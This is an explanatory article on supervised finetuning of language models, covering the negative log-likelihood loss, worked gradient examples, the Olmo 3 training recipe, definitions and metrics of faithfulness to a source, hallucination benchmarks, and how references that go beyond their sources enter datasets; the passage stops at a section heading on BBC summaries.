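# Finetuning generative models on reference outputs and the limits of maximum-likelihood supervision

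## How finetuning on reference outputs works

Supervised finetuning (SFT) further trains a generative model on pairs of inputs and reference outputs, such as a news article and a journalist's summary of it, or a photograph and its caption. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each reference given its input. Most published recipes for building a language assistant include an SFT stage. Yet a model can do well on this objective and still write summaries with dates, names and causes that don't appear in the article.

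### Tokens, base models and references

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these next-token probabilities:

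$$P_\theta(w_1 w_2 \cdots w_T) = P_\theta(w_1) \cdot P_\theta(w_2 \mid w_1) \cdot P_\theta(w_3 \mid w_1 w_2) \cdots P_\theta(w_T \mid w_1 \cdots w_{T-1})$$

Here each w is a token, T is the number of tokens, and θ denotes the model's weights, the numbers that training changes. To generate text, software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

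Pretraining sets a model's weights by training it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other material. The result is a base model, which continues text well but follows requests badly. Lambert gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" because a list of questions is a plausible document. After SFT, the same model answers that the capital is Paris.

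The source is the material that an output is supposed to convey, such as a document, table, image or conversation. The reference is the output in the training data that the model learns to reproduce. Some inputs, like the question about France, contain no source, so the model has to answer from its weights. Researchers also call the reference the "ground truth" or "gold" output, though these names can overstate its quality. Ettinger and colleagues collected about 2.27 million SFT examples for Olmo 3's reasoning models, and other language models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the references.

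### One training step

Suppose the source is a council notice that reads "Mill Lane bridge will close on 4 May for repairs", the instruction asks for a headline, and the reference is "Bridge closes in May". For simplicity, assume each word is one token and an end-of-text marker follows the last word.

The training software joins the instruction, the source and the reference into one sequence, with markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. At each position in the reference, the model outputs a distribution over the next token, given the instruction, the source and the reference's earlier tokens. When it predicts "in", the preceding words are "Bridge closes", even if the model would have begun with "Council to" on its own. This procedure is called teacher forcing, a name Ronald Williams and David Zipser introduced in 1989 for training recurrent networks. It is convenient because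 the whole reference is available in advance, so a transformer (the architecture of most current language models) can compute its predictions for all positions in parallel without generating anything, but in use the model has to continue its own text.

The loss for each reference token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token.

| Reference token | Probability from the model | Cost in nats |
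|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| closes | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| in | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| May | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| end marker | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Whole reference | 0.072 | 2.63 |

The probabilities multiply and the costs add. Raising a token from 0.25 to 0.5 saves 0.69 nats, and so does any other doubling, including one from 0.001 to 0.002. The total is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), also known as log loss or cross-entropy loss:

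$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In this formula, x is the input, including any source, y is the reference, and π is the model's probability. Training minimizes the average of this quantity over the dataset. Lambert notes that pretraining uses the same loss function. One difference is that SFT masks the input and sums only over the reference's tokens, so the model learns to produce responses but not to predict what users type. In a conversation with several turns, engineers include either every assistant turn in the loss or only the last one.

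Next the software has to work out how to change the weights. Just before it outputs probabilities, the model computes a raw score, or logit, z for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total, which gives probabilities that sum to 1. The cost of reference token y is therefore

$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

and its derivative with respect to any logit is very simple:

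$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the predicted probability minus 1 for the reference token, and just the predicted probability for every other token. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, describe SFT as moving the model at each position toward a target distribution with all its probability on the reference token.

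Suppose the model gives the first word of the headline a probability of 0.25 for "Bridge", 0.40 for "Council", 0.20 for "Mill" and 0.15 for "Repairs", ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. The derivatives of the loss with respect to their logits are −0.75, +0.40, +0.20 and +0.15. Training moves against the derivative, so it raises the logit for "Bridge" and lowers the other three, each in proportion to its word's probability. If we could take a step of size 1 against this gradient directly on the logits, the probability of "Bridge" would rise from 0.25 to about 0.49, and the loss would fall from 1.39 to 0.72 nats. "Council" is also a good way to begin this headline, but its probability would drop from 0.40 to about 0.25 only because the reference begins differently.

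Training changes the logits only by changing the weights. The software uses backpropagation to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, averages these derivatives over a batch of examples, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The size of the shift depends on the learning rate, and Lambert puts typical SFT learning rates one to two orders of magnitude below those of pretraining. OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, had a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT, with only 256 prompts in an SFT batch. The SFT rate is low because the aim is to adjust the model to a narrower kind of text without damaging what it already does well.

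The gradient of the loss with respect to a reference token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. It is therefore close to 0 for likely tokens and close to its maximum of 1 for unlikely ones. The typical probability of a reference token varies widely by subject. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports the average probability that base models gave to reference tokens before any finetuning. For mathematics it was 0.81 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.76 with Llama-3.1-8B. It was about 0.5 for medical reasoning, and about 0.01 for puzzles that use letters drawn with keyboard characters, a format that is rare in pretraining data. The loss is 0.21 nats on a token with probability 0.81 and 4.6 nats on one with probability 0.01.

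### Where the loss reaches its minimum

Each finetuning step makes the model more likely to produce one reference output. Across a dataset, these updates conflict because different writers would summarize the same source differently, so the finetuned model depends on how the updates balance.

Write P(y | x) for the distribution of references that the data-collection process would produce for input x. The expected NLL for that input splits into two parts:

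$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \underbrace{\sum_y P(y \mid x) \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}}_{\text{KL divergence from } P \text{ to } \pi_\theta} + \underbrace{\left(-\sum_y P(y \mid x) \log P(y \mid x)\right)}_{\text{entropy of } P}$$

The identity follows from splitting the logarithm of the fraction into log P minus log π, since the log P terms then cancel. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, is zero only when the two are identical, and depends on the order of the two distributions. The entropy measures how much the references vary and does not depend on θ, so training cannot change it. *Unraveling Syntax (2025)* proves the identity for language models in general, and *Triple-to-Text (2019)* uses it for a system that turns database facts into sentences.

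Suppose, for example, that three quarters of writers would give a source headline A and one quarter would give it headline B. A model that assigns each headline a probability of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.693 nats, and one that assigns 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B has a loss of 0.655. The loss is lowest when the model assigns 0.75 and 0.25, where it equals the entropy of the writers' distribution, 0.562. A model that always chose A would do badly, because every B in the data would add a very large loss. With unlimited capacity and data, and an optimizer that finds the minimum, the model would reproduce the distribution of references exactly.

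*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models (2026)* gives a reason to think log loss is special. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities, and it is local if the score depends only on the probability assigned to what happened. Log loss is the only rule with both properties, apart from rescaling and adding a constant. Locality matters because a dataset records only what a writer wrote, without probabilities for the alternatives.

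*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings (2025)* estimates the constant, the entropy of text, at about 0.71 bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one English letter. The estimate comes from the lowest loss that any model in a large collection reached, so strictly it is an upper bound. Still, a loss well above zero can be close to the best possible, and one cannot tell from the loss alone how much of it comes from a fault in the model and how much from ordinary variety in the references.

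Real finetuning falls short of the ideal because it uses a finite set of references, often only one per source, and the surest way to minimize the loss on that set is to memorize it. Ettinger and colleagues stopped after two passes through the data to avoid this kind of overfitting. A model's behavior on new sources depends on how it generalizes, which the identity does not describe. The identity does show that the target of training is the references as they are, including their flaws.

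### Why this is the default

Much of the appeal is practical. *Select and Improve (2026)* sets the SFT objective beside that of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs and training reinforces those that earn a high reward:

$$\text{SFT: maximize } \sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi(y \mid x) \qquad\qquad \text{RL: maximize } \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x, y)\right]$$

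SFT needs a file of inputs paired with reference outputs. RL can do without references, but it needs fresh outputs from the current model and a function R that scores them. For a mathematics problem, R can compare the final answer with the known one. Summaries have no such ready-made check, but there are plenty to imitate because people have long written them for their own purposes. Where they haven't, another model can generate them. Lambert says the early recipe behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples, mostly human-written. Later recipes use a million or more, largely synthetic.

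Sampling responses during RL also takes a lot of compute. In the RL stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and Ettinger and colleagues used 20 machines to generate them and 8 to train on them. The training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting. The team estimated that generation used about five times as much GPU compute as training. An SFT run for the same model used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. A later extension of the RL run used 224 GPUs for 21 days, or about 113,000 GPU-hours.

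SFT also trains the model on every token of a reference, so a 500-token reference provides 500 separate predictions to correct. The RL method in Olmo 3 samples a group of responses to each prompt and learns from the differences between their scores. If all the responses succeed or all fail, there is nothing to learn from, and the software discards the group. A base model that almost never succeeds would produce mostly discarded groups, but it can learn from a reference immediately.

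NLL is not the best loss for every dataset. Li and colleagues compared it with a loss of 1 − p per token, which greatly reduces the influence of tokens to which the model assigns low probability. They finetuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked mathematics solutions and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks. NLL raised accuracy from 20.2% to 22.7%, and the alternative raised it to 36.5%. The two losses performed almost equally in medical reasoning, and NLL did clearly better on the keyboard-lettering puzzles. The researchers' explanation is that when a strong pretrained model assigns a reference token low probability, that judgment is often correct, while a weak model has no such knowledge to preserve. This seems plausible, and it is a reason to doubt that NLL should be used everywhere. But both losses still train the model to imitate the reference, and differ only in how strongly they do so.

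### Its place in a full recipe

SFT is rarely the last stage. Olmo 3 is a useful example because the team released its data, code and intermediate models. After pretraining, the model was trained on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material, heavy in mathematics, code and question answering, and then extended to longer documents. Next came SFT, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two responses, and finally RL, with rewards from automatic checks or a judging model. *Tulu 3 (2024)*, an earlier recipe, already used SFT, DPO and RL in that order.

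Ettinger and colleagues give the scores of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after each stage. A selection:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (obeying exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
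| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, scored by a model) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

After SFT, Olmo 3 had already reached most of its final performance in mathematics and programming. The later stages greatly improved how well it followed exact instructions, where a program can check the result, but left factual recall slightly below its level after SFT. Further SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B, another strong open model, made Olmo 3 worse. The same responses helped when DPO contrasted each one with a poor response from a much smaller model.

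Olmo 3's recipe is simpler than those the largest developers now use. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert and Timbers, who both worked on Olmo 3, explain that SFT used to be a generally useful stage by itself. In recipes that follow DeepSeek R1, it serves more as a "cold start" that gets the model to the point where RL can work, and DPO has largely dropped out of the leading recipes. For several 2026 models, developers then train separate specialists and merge them into one student model, which generates text while the specialists correct its token probabilities. MiMo Flash V2, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 all still start post-training with SFT. Closed developers publish much less, so it is uncertain how far this holds for them.

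### Where the source enters

In the bridge example, suppose the person who wrote the reference misread the notice and put "Bridge closes in June". The model, which has the notice in its input, gives "May" 0.90 and "June" 0.05. The loss at that position is 3.00 nats, compared with 0.11 for the correct reference. The derivative is −0.95 for "June" and +0.90 for "May", so the update shifts probability from the correct month to the wrong one. The update is also much larger than the correct reference would have caused.

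The source x affects training because the model's probabilities are conditioned on it. When references follow their sources closely, the model has to use the source to predict them, which is how SFT teaches summarization. But x enters the loss only as input that the model may use. No term in the loss compares the reference or the model's own output with the source.

Any such check has to happen outside the loss, when someone assembles the data. Ettinger and colleagues ran test cases on the code in their references and verified that responses to precise instructions met the stated constraints. The other filters they list for SFT data remove problems such as incomplete reasoning, heavy repetition and mentions of other developers, but none compares an answer with a document in its prompt. For answers based on a document, the loss measures how probable the reference is given the document, and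 nothing in the training step checks whether the document supports the reference.

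## What faithfulness to a source means and how it is measured

The training loss never compares a text with its source, so faithfulness has to be measured separately. An output is faithful if the source supports everything the output states. It is factual if everything it states is true, whatever the source says. Content that the source does not support is called a hallucination, though many writers also use that word for false answers to questions that come with no source.

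Studies differ in how much inference they allow when judging whether a source supports a claim. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a paper on how people rate faithfulness, strictly requires its model judge to check that the source directly supports or trivially entails each factual claim, and to fail doubtful cases. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) accepts any information that a reader can infer from the document. For example, from the notice that Mill Lane bridge will close on 4 May for repairs, a reader could reasonably guess that drivers can't cross it on 5 May. But the repairs might take only a day, so two careful raters could disagree about whether the notice supports that claim.

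Faithfulness also differs from completeness, which is how much of the source's important content the output conveys, and from similarity to the reference. Suppose an article says that the Mill Lane bridge will close in May for repairs, and the reference headline is "Bridge closes in May". The headline "Bridge closes in June" is unfaithful because it gives the wrong month, even though it matches three of the reference's four words. "Mill Lane crossing to shut for repairs" is faithful, although it shares no words with the reference.

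Maynez and colleagues divide hallucinations into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents what the source says, as in "Bridge repairs end on 4 May". An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source does not say, as in "Bridge closes in May after flood damage". Their main example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One model's summary called his Labour rival "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic error because it combines a name and an office from the article in a way the article doesn't support. Another model renamed the winner "Nigel Goldsmith". Maynez and colleagues class "Nigel" as extrinsic because the word appears nowhere in the article. But it also contradicts the name in the article, and some other annotation schemes would class it as intrinsic because they define intrinsic errors by contradiction.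 Counts of the two kinds are therefore hard to compare across studies.

### Three hard cases

The Goldsmith article does not say which year the election was in. A finetuned GPT model added "2016", which was correct and also appeared in the journalist's own summary. By the definitions above, "2016" is an extrinsic hallucination, but because it is true, Maynez and colleagues call it a factual hallucination. They say researchers have not agreed on whether to tolerate such additions, but they would accept them where they make a summary better, just as a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, instead told their raters to count any addition against a sentence "even if it is true/valuable information".

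The dispute is about what makes a good output, which surely depends on what the user asked for. The strict definition is still worth keeping for measurement, because one can check faithfulness against the source alone, without researching whether added facts are true. Added facts are also likely to be wrong, at least from older models. In Maynez and colleagues' human study of news summaries, over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

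If the council misprinted its notice and the bridge will really close on 14 May, a headline that repeats "4 May" is false, though still faithful to the notice. Silently correcting the date would make the headline true but unfaithful. A writer who knows the right date can avoid the conflict by attributing both dates ("the notice gives 4 May, but the council's website gives 14 May"), so that readers can see where each came from. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of models that override what a document claims, judges each output against the document alone, whether or not the claim is true.

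The last case is an output that copies one sentence and omits the rest. If a leaflet reads "Take two tablets a day. Never take them with alcohol", a summary with only the first sentence is faithful but dangerously incomplete. An omission becomes unfaithful when it changes the meaning of what remains. If a trial found a benefit only in patients under 50, "the trial found a benefit in patients under 50" is faithful even if it leaves out harm to older patients, but "the drug benefits patients" overstates the result. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of clinical-trial summaries, defines faithfulness differently and includes selective reporting as one of its six dimensions.

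A measure of faithfulness alone therefore rewards models for saying very little. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a report, and answers that wind energy is clean and renewable but has some challenges. The report fully supports this answer, but the answer is useless. The benchmark checks for such responses separately and counts them as failures.

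### The Michael Dahlquist example

The easiest way to score an output automatically is to compare it with the reference. Dhingra and colleagues show how this goes wrong on WikiBio, a dataset that pairs the fact table from a Wikipedia biography with the article's opening sentence. The table for Michael Dahlquist gives his name, the dates and places of his birth and death, his occupation (drummer) and his instrument (drums). The reference also mentions a band, which is not in the table. References that add information in this way are called divergent, and they make up 62% of those in WikiBio.

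Dhingra and colleagues wrote three candidate sentences to compare with this reference. All four sentences begin with the name, the two dates and "was a drummer", and differ only in what follows:

| Sentence | What follows "was a drummer" | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | in the Seattle band Silkworm | | | |
| Candidate 1 | in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
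| Candidate 2 | (nothing) | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Candidate 3 | from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Candidate 1 is the worst because it is false. Candidate 3 is the best because it conveys more of the table than candidate 2 and adds nothing to it, though a very strict rater might object that being born in Seattle is not quite the same as being from Seattle. However, BLEU ranks candidate 1 highest, and ROUGE ranks candidate 3 lowest.

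BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens. For each n from 1 to 4, it computes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and multiplies it by a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference. The reference has 22 tokens, including punctuation. Candidate 1 has 23, and all but "California", "Grateful" and "Dead" match. The shares for longer n-grams are slightly lower, and the mean is 0.79, with no length penalty. Every token of candidate 2 matches, but it has only 17 tokens, so the penalty cuts its score by about a quarter. Candidate 3 gets credit for the word "Seattle" in its ending but not for any longer n-gram there, because the reference has "the Seattle band" where the candidate has "from Seattle, Washington".

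ROUGE also counts overlap with the reference, but puts more emphasis on how much of the reference reappears in the candidate. "In the" and "band" raise candidate 1's score, although they introduce a false claim. Neither measure uses the table, so "Grateful Dead" and "Washington" both count only as mismatches.

The same thing happens with real outputs. One summary of the Goldsmith article stated that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had won the mayoralty, which gets the party, the name and the result wrong. It scored 45.7 for single-word overlap, while a summary whose only error was calling Goldsmith a "former" candidate scored 50.0.

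### How PARENT uses the table

Dhingra and colleagues' measure, PARENT, compares the output with both the reference and the table. It first estimates the probability w(g) that the table supports each n-gram g. The simpler of their two estimation methods sets w(g) to the share of the n-gram's tokens that appear anywhere in the table. "Seattle" gets 1, "Grateful Dead" gets 0, and "from Seattle" gets 0.5.

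The second step is precision, or how much of the output is correct. An n-gram earns full credit if the reference contains it, and otherwise earns w(g):

$$E_p^n = \frac{\sum_{g} \#_G(g)\,\left[\Pr(g \in R) + \Pr(g \notin R)\,w(g)\right]}{\sum_{g} \#_G(g)}$$

In this formula, G is the output, R is the reference, and #(g) is the number of times g occurs in the output. Pr(g ∈ R) is the share of those occurrences that the reference can match. In candidate 3, "from", "Washington" and an extra comma have no match in the reference, so 18 of 21 tokens match. The table contains "Washington" and commas, which raises the single-token precision to 20/21. Candidate 1 stays at 20/23 because the table contains none of its three unmatched words. As with BLEU, the final precision is the geometric mean of the precisions for n from 1 to 4.

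PARENT also measures recall, the share of the expected content that appears in the output, once against the reference and once against the table. Recall against the reference weights each reference n-gram by w(g), so candidates are not penalized for omitting "Silkworm", which has a weight of 0. "Seattle" has full weight, and only candidate 3 includes it. Recall against the table uses the longest sequence of each entry's tokens that appears in the same order in the output. For the birth entry, ignoring punctuation, candidates 1 and 2 contain three of the five tokens and candidate 3 contains all five.

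The final steps combine these numbers:

$$E_r = E_r(R)^{1-\lambda} \cdot E_r(T)^{\lambda}, \qquad \text{PARENT} = \frac{2\,E_p\,E_r}{E_p + E_r}$$

T is the table, and λ is the weight given to recall against the table. λ is higher when the reference covers little of the table, and it averages 0.6 on WikiBio. In effect, precision counts generated text as correct if it is in the reference or the table, while recall against the reference measures only how much the output includes of what is in both.

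To test PARENT, Dhingra and colleagues collected 8,800 human choices between pairs of sentences, covering 1,100 tables and 16 models. Raters considered naturalness and informativeness as well as faithfulness. Across four types of system, the correlation with human scores was 0.52 for ROUGE, 0.55 for BLEU and 0.91 for PARENT. Across 13 settings of the best type, it was −0.59 for ROUGE, 0.41 for BLEU and 0.76 for PARENT, so tuning that system by ROUGE would have tended to select worse settings. Without the w(g) terms, PARENT's average correlation over the two comparisons fell from 0.84 to 0.17, so most of its advantage comes from using the table.

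PARENT is much less reliable on individual sentences. It agreed with the human choice in about 60% of pairs, compared with 56% for BLEU and 50% expected by chance. It is also weak at detecting intrinsic errors, because word overlap doesn't capture how the words relate to each other. "Born in Skokie" scores as high as "died in Skokie", since the table contains all the important words.

PARENT also has a problem that has grown since 2019. It gives full credit for "Silkworm" because the reference contains the word. Dhingra and colleagues justified this by saying that no system would plausibly produce the word without seeing it in the table, but a large pretrained model may well have learned which band Dahlquist played in. PARENT would then reward the kind of addition that the raters were told to mark down.

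### Measuring against the source alone

Faithfulness can also be measured by comparing the output with the source instead of the reference. An entailment model is a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another, and its estimate of whether the source implies the output can be used as a faithfulness score. Maynez and colleagues found that such scores tracked human judgments of faithfulness better than ROUGE did. They also did better than BERTScore, which compares words by meaning rather than spelling but still relies on the reference.

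A single score for a long text can hide a small error, and the classifier also makes mistakes. Vectara, which sells hallucination detection, runs a public leaderboard using a similar detector that scores each summary from 0 to 1 and counts anything below 0.5 as hallucinated. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* (2026) compares detectors on a set of labelled answers and lists Vectara's with a precision of 100% and a recall of 26.9%. Every answer it flagged did contain a hallucination, but it missed nearly three quarters of the hallucinated answers. If the detector performs similarly on the leaderboard, the published hallucination rates are far too low.

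Evaluators can locate errors more precisely by splitting the output into claims and checking each one. Candidate 1 splits into five claims: the birth date, the death date, the occupation, membership of the Grateful Dead, and the band's home in California. The table supports three of the five, so the score is 60%. But an evaluator who treats "the California band Grateful Dead" as one claim gets three out of four, or 75%, for the same sentence. A model can also raise its score by padding the output with safe claims. A claim such as "He died there" can't be checked until someone restores the name and the place.

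Splitting also adds a step that can fail. Dhingra and colleagues trained a model to turn sentences back into table entries, then compared those entries with the real table. The extraction model had an F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 35%, but the best version of this metric still ranked systems nearly as well as PARENT, presumably because many of the extraction errors averaged out over 1,100 tables. Such averaging doesn't help when checking whether one particular sentence is faithful.

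The most common method now is to ask a general-purpose language model. The judge receives the source, the output and written criteria, and returns a verdict. This handles paraphrase and long documents far better than word overlap. To see how well such judges agree with people, Cheng and colleagues had several models judge 320 responses that human raters had already labelled. People had marked 252 as grounded, meaning that the prompt supported every claim that needed support, and 68 as not grounded. Precision and recall figures for the two judges they chose imply the following counts:

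| Judge | Caught, of 68 ungrounded | Wrongly flagged, of 252 grounded | Share of all 320 passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 64% |

A judge that passed every response would have agreed with the human raters 79% of the time, more often than either of the two chosen judges did. But raw agreement is a bad way to choose a judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest agreement, 81%, and caught only 10 of the 68 ungrounded responses. Cheng and colleagues instead used a score that gives the grounded and ungrounded classes equal weight. The two judges they chose passed about 70% of responses on average, while the human raters passed 79%, so the judges were too harsh on this sample.

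Models also tend to favour their own outputs when they act as judges, so Cheng and colleagues used judges from two developers. This reduces the bias toward any single model but does little to help a model from a third developer. The human labels are also uncertain. When Dhingra and colleagues asked three people whether a table supported its reference, agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.30 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

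### How often current models add unsupported content

FACTS Grounding, the document-based part of the FACTS benchmark, gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The tasks include question answering, summarization and rewriting, in fields such as medicine, law and finance. A response fails if a judge finds any ungrounded claim in it or decides that it avoids the request. In March 2026, Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI benchmarks, reported that GPT-5.2 led the public leaderboard with 76.17%, which means that nearly a quarter of its responses failed.

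*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes another approach from Vectara. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and giving them to the model along with the question.) This paper introduces FaithJudge, a model judge that sees examples of hallucinations that people have annotated, and applies it to summaries, answers and descriptions of data. The table puts results from *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) beside those of Cheng and colleagues and Vectara's own leaderboard, as percentages of outputs that failed:

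| Model | FACTS Grounding, December 2025 | Vectara leaderboard, late 2025 | FaithJudge, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8 | – | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.1 | – | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 30.4 | over 10 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.0 | 13.6 | – |
| Grok 4 | 45.3 | over 10 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.4 | – | 11.9 |

The same model can fail 30% of the time on one benchmark and 6% on another, partly because answers differ in length. If each claim has a 99% chance of being grounded, independently of the others, an answer with 5 claims is fully grounded 95% of the time, and one with 30 claims only 74% of the time. Benchmarks also use different judges and treat evasive answers differently. FACTS Grounding counts evasive answers as failures, so its failure rate is higher than the rate of unsupported content, while Vectara excludes refusals from its hallucination rate and reports them separately.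 I would not treat any of these percentages as a model's general hallucination rate.

Newer models are not reliably more faithful to their sources. Gemini 3 Pro did worse on FACTS Grounding than Gemini 2.5 Pro, by more than the margin of error, and GPT-5.1 failed half the time, compared with 30% for GPT-5. Evasive answers could explain some of these worse results. On Vectara's leaderboard at launch, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%, while several much stronger reasoning models were above 10%. Hallucination rates there also rose with the length and complexity of the article.

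Most of these results come from models released in 2025, and later ones may have improved. *Faithful by Design*, from July 2026, is more recent and covers only 51 summaries of clinical trials, but it separates the kinds of error. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the summaries, and annotators scored them on six dimensions from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average score for statistical claims was 2.73, so the models usually reported the numbers correctly. The average score for unsupported claims was 1.55, the lowest of the six, and all three models regularly added statements that the annotators could not trace to the trial record.

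## References that say more than the source supports

One reason finetuned models add unsupported content is that many of their references contain it too. The argument runs as follows:

1. The expected NLL is lowest when the model's distribution of outputs equals the distribution of references.
2. In many datasets, a large share of the references contain information that their sources do not support.
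3. A model that fits such a dataset perfectly will therefore add unsupported information about as often as its references do.

Statement 1 follows from the KL identity. Statement 2 is true of some datasets but not others. Statement 3 describes an ideal model, so we still have to check how closely real models resemble it.

### A band name that the table lacks

Suppose a dataset has 100 tables about drummers, almost identical apart from names and dates, and none of them lists a band. Sixty of the references add one, as the Dahlquist reference does with Silkworm, and the other forty stop after "was a drummer". If q is the probability that the model goes on to name a band, its expected loss at that point is

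$$-0.6 \log q - 0.4 \log (1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.67 nats. A model with q = 0.01 would almost never add a band and would be far more faithful, but its loss would be 2.77 nats. Further training would push q back up toward 0.6.

Having begun the phrase, the model has to choose a band. The people who wrote the references knew which band each drummer played in, but nothing in the table picks it out. The lowest loss comes from spreading probability over bands in proportion to how often the references name them. If band i has a share s of all the drummers, a model that samples from these shares names the right band with probability

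$$\sum_i s_i^2$$

When the model adds a band, its chance of being right is at most the share of the most common band among the references that name one. If the 60 references name 60 different bands, that chance is 1 in 60. Given 100 new tables of the same kind, the model would add a band about 60 times and get it right about once, even though every reference was true.

These numbers assume that the software samples tokens according to their probabilities. If it always took the most likely next token, it would add a band to all 100 sentences, because adding one has a probability of 0.6 and leaving it out has a probability of 0.4. If it searched for the most likely whole sentence, it would add none, because a sentence with any particular band has a probability of 0.01, while the sentence without one has a probability of 0.4. The same trained model can therefore make many more or many fewer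 additions, depending on how the software picks its output.

### How divergent references get into datasets

Finetuning on reference outputs can take hundreds of thousands of pairs, and paying people to write that many is expensive. Researchers have therefore often taken texts written for other purposes and automatically matched each with a document or table on the same subject. The writers weren't working only from that source, so they drew on whatever they knew. WikiBio was built this way, which helps explain why 62% of its references contain information that their tables lack. XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles, uses each article's introductory sentence as the summary and the rest of the article as the source. A journalist who has given a first name or a date in the introduction may have no reason to repeat it in the rest of the article.

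Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ToTTo*, describe this kind of matching in detail. They collected tables and sentences from Wikipedia and counted them as a pair if one of three tests succeeded:

- The sentence and the table were on the same page and shared a number, other than a date, with at least three non-zero digits.
- The sentence matched at least three different cells in one row of the table.
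- The sentence linked to a list page whose table linked back to the sentence's page.

These tests select sentences that are probably about the table, but they can't show whether the table supports everything in them. Annotators found that in about 30% of the pairs, the table supported no part of the sentence.

In medicine, the writer of a note or report usually has a much fuller record than the dataset includes. *Personalized Clinical Note Generation from Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2024) uses 24,688 recorded visits with notes by human scribes. The sections on the physical examination and the treatment plan often contain results that nobody said aloud, because the scribe took them from the patient's electronic record or from standard wording. Therapists' notes also contain some claims that no system could produce from the session transcript, according to *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient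 AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026). Radiologists routinely compare an X-ray with earlier ones, which many datasets leave out.

References written by experts can have these mismatches too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham et al., 2026) audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets against the transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed materially from its transcript, and the notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one dataset and 7.1 in the other. In the first dataset, 56% of all discrepancies, including minor ones, were facts missing from the note. Most of the others were plain errors or tentative statements recorded as certain. In one case, the doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion" and the note recorded a definite diagnosis. A model trained on these notes would learn to leave facts out as well as to overstate them.

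### The BBC summaries

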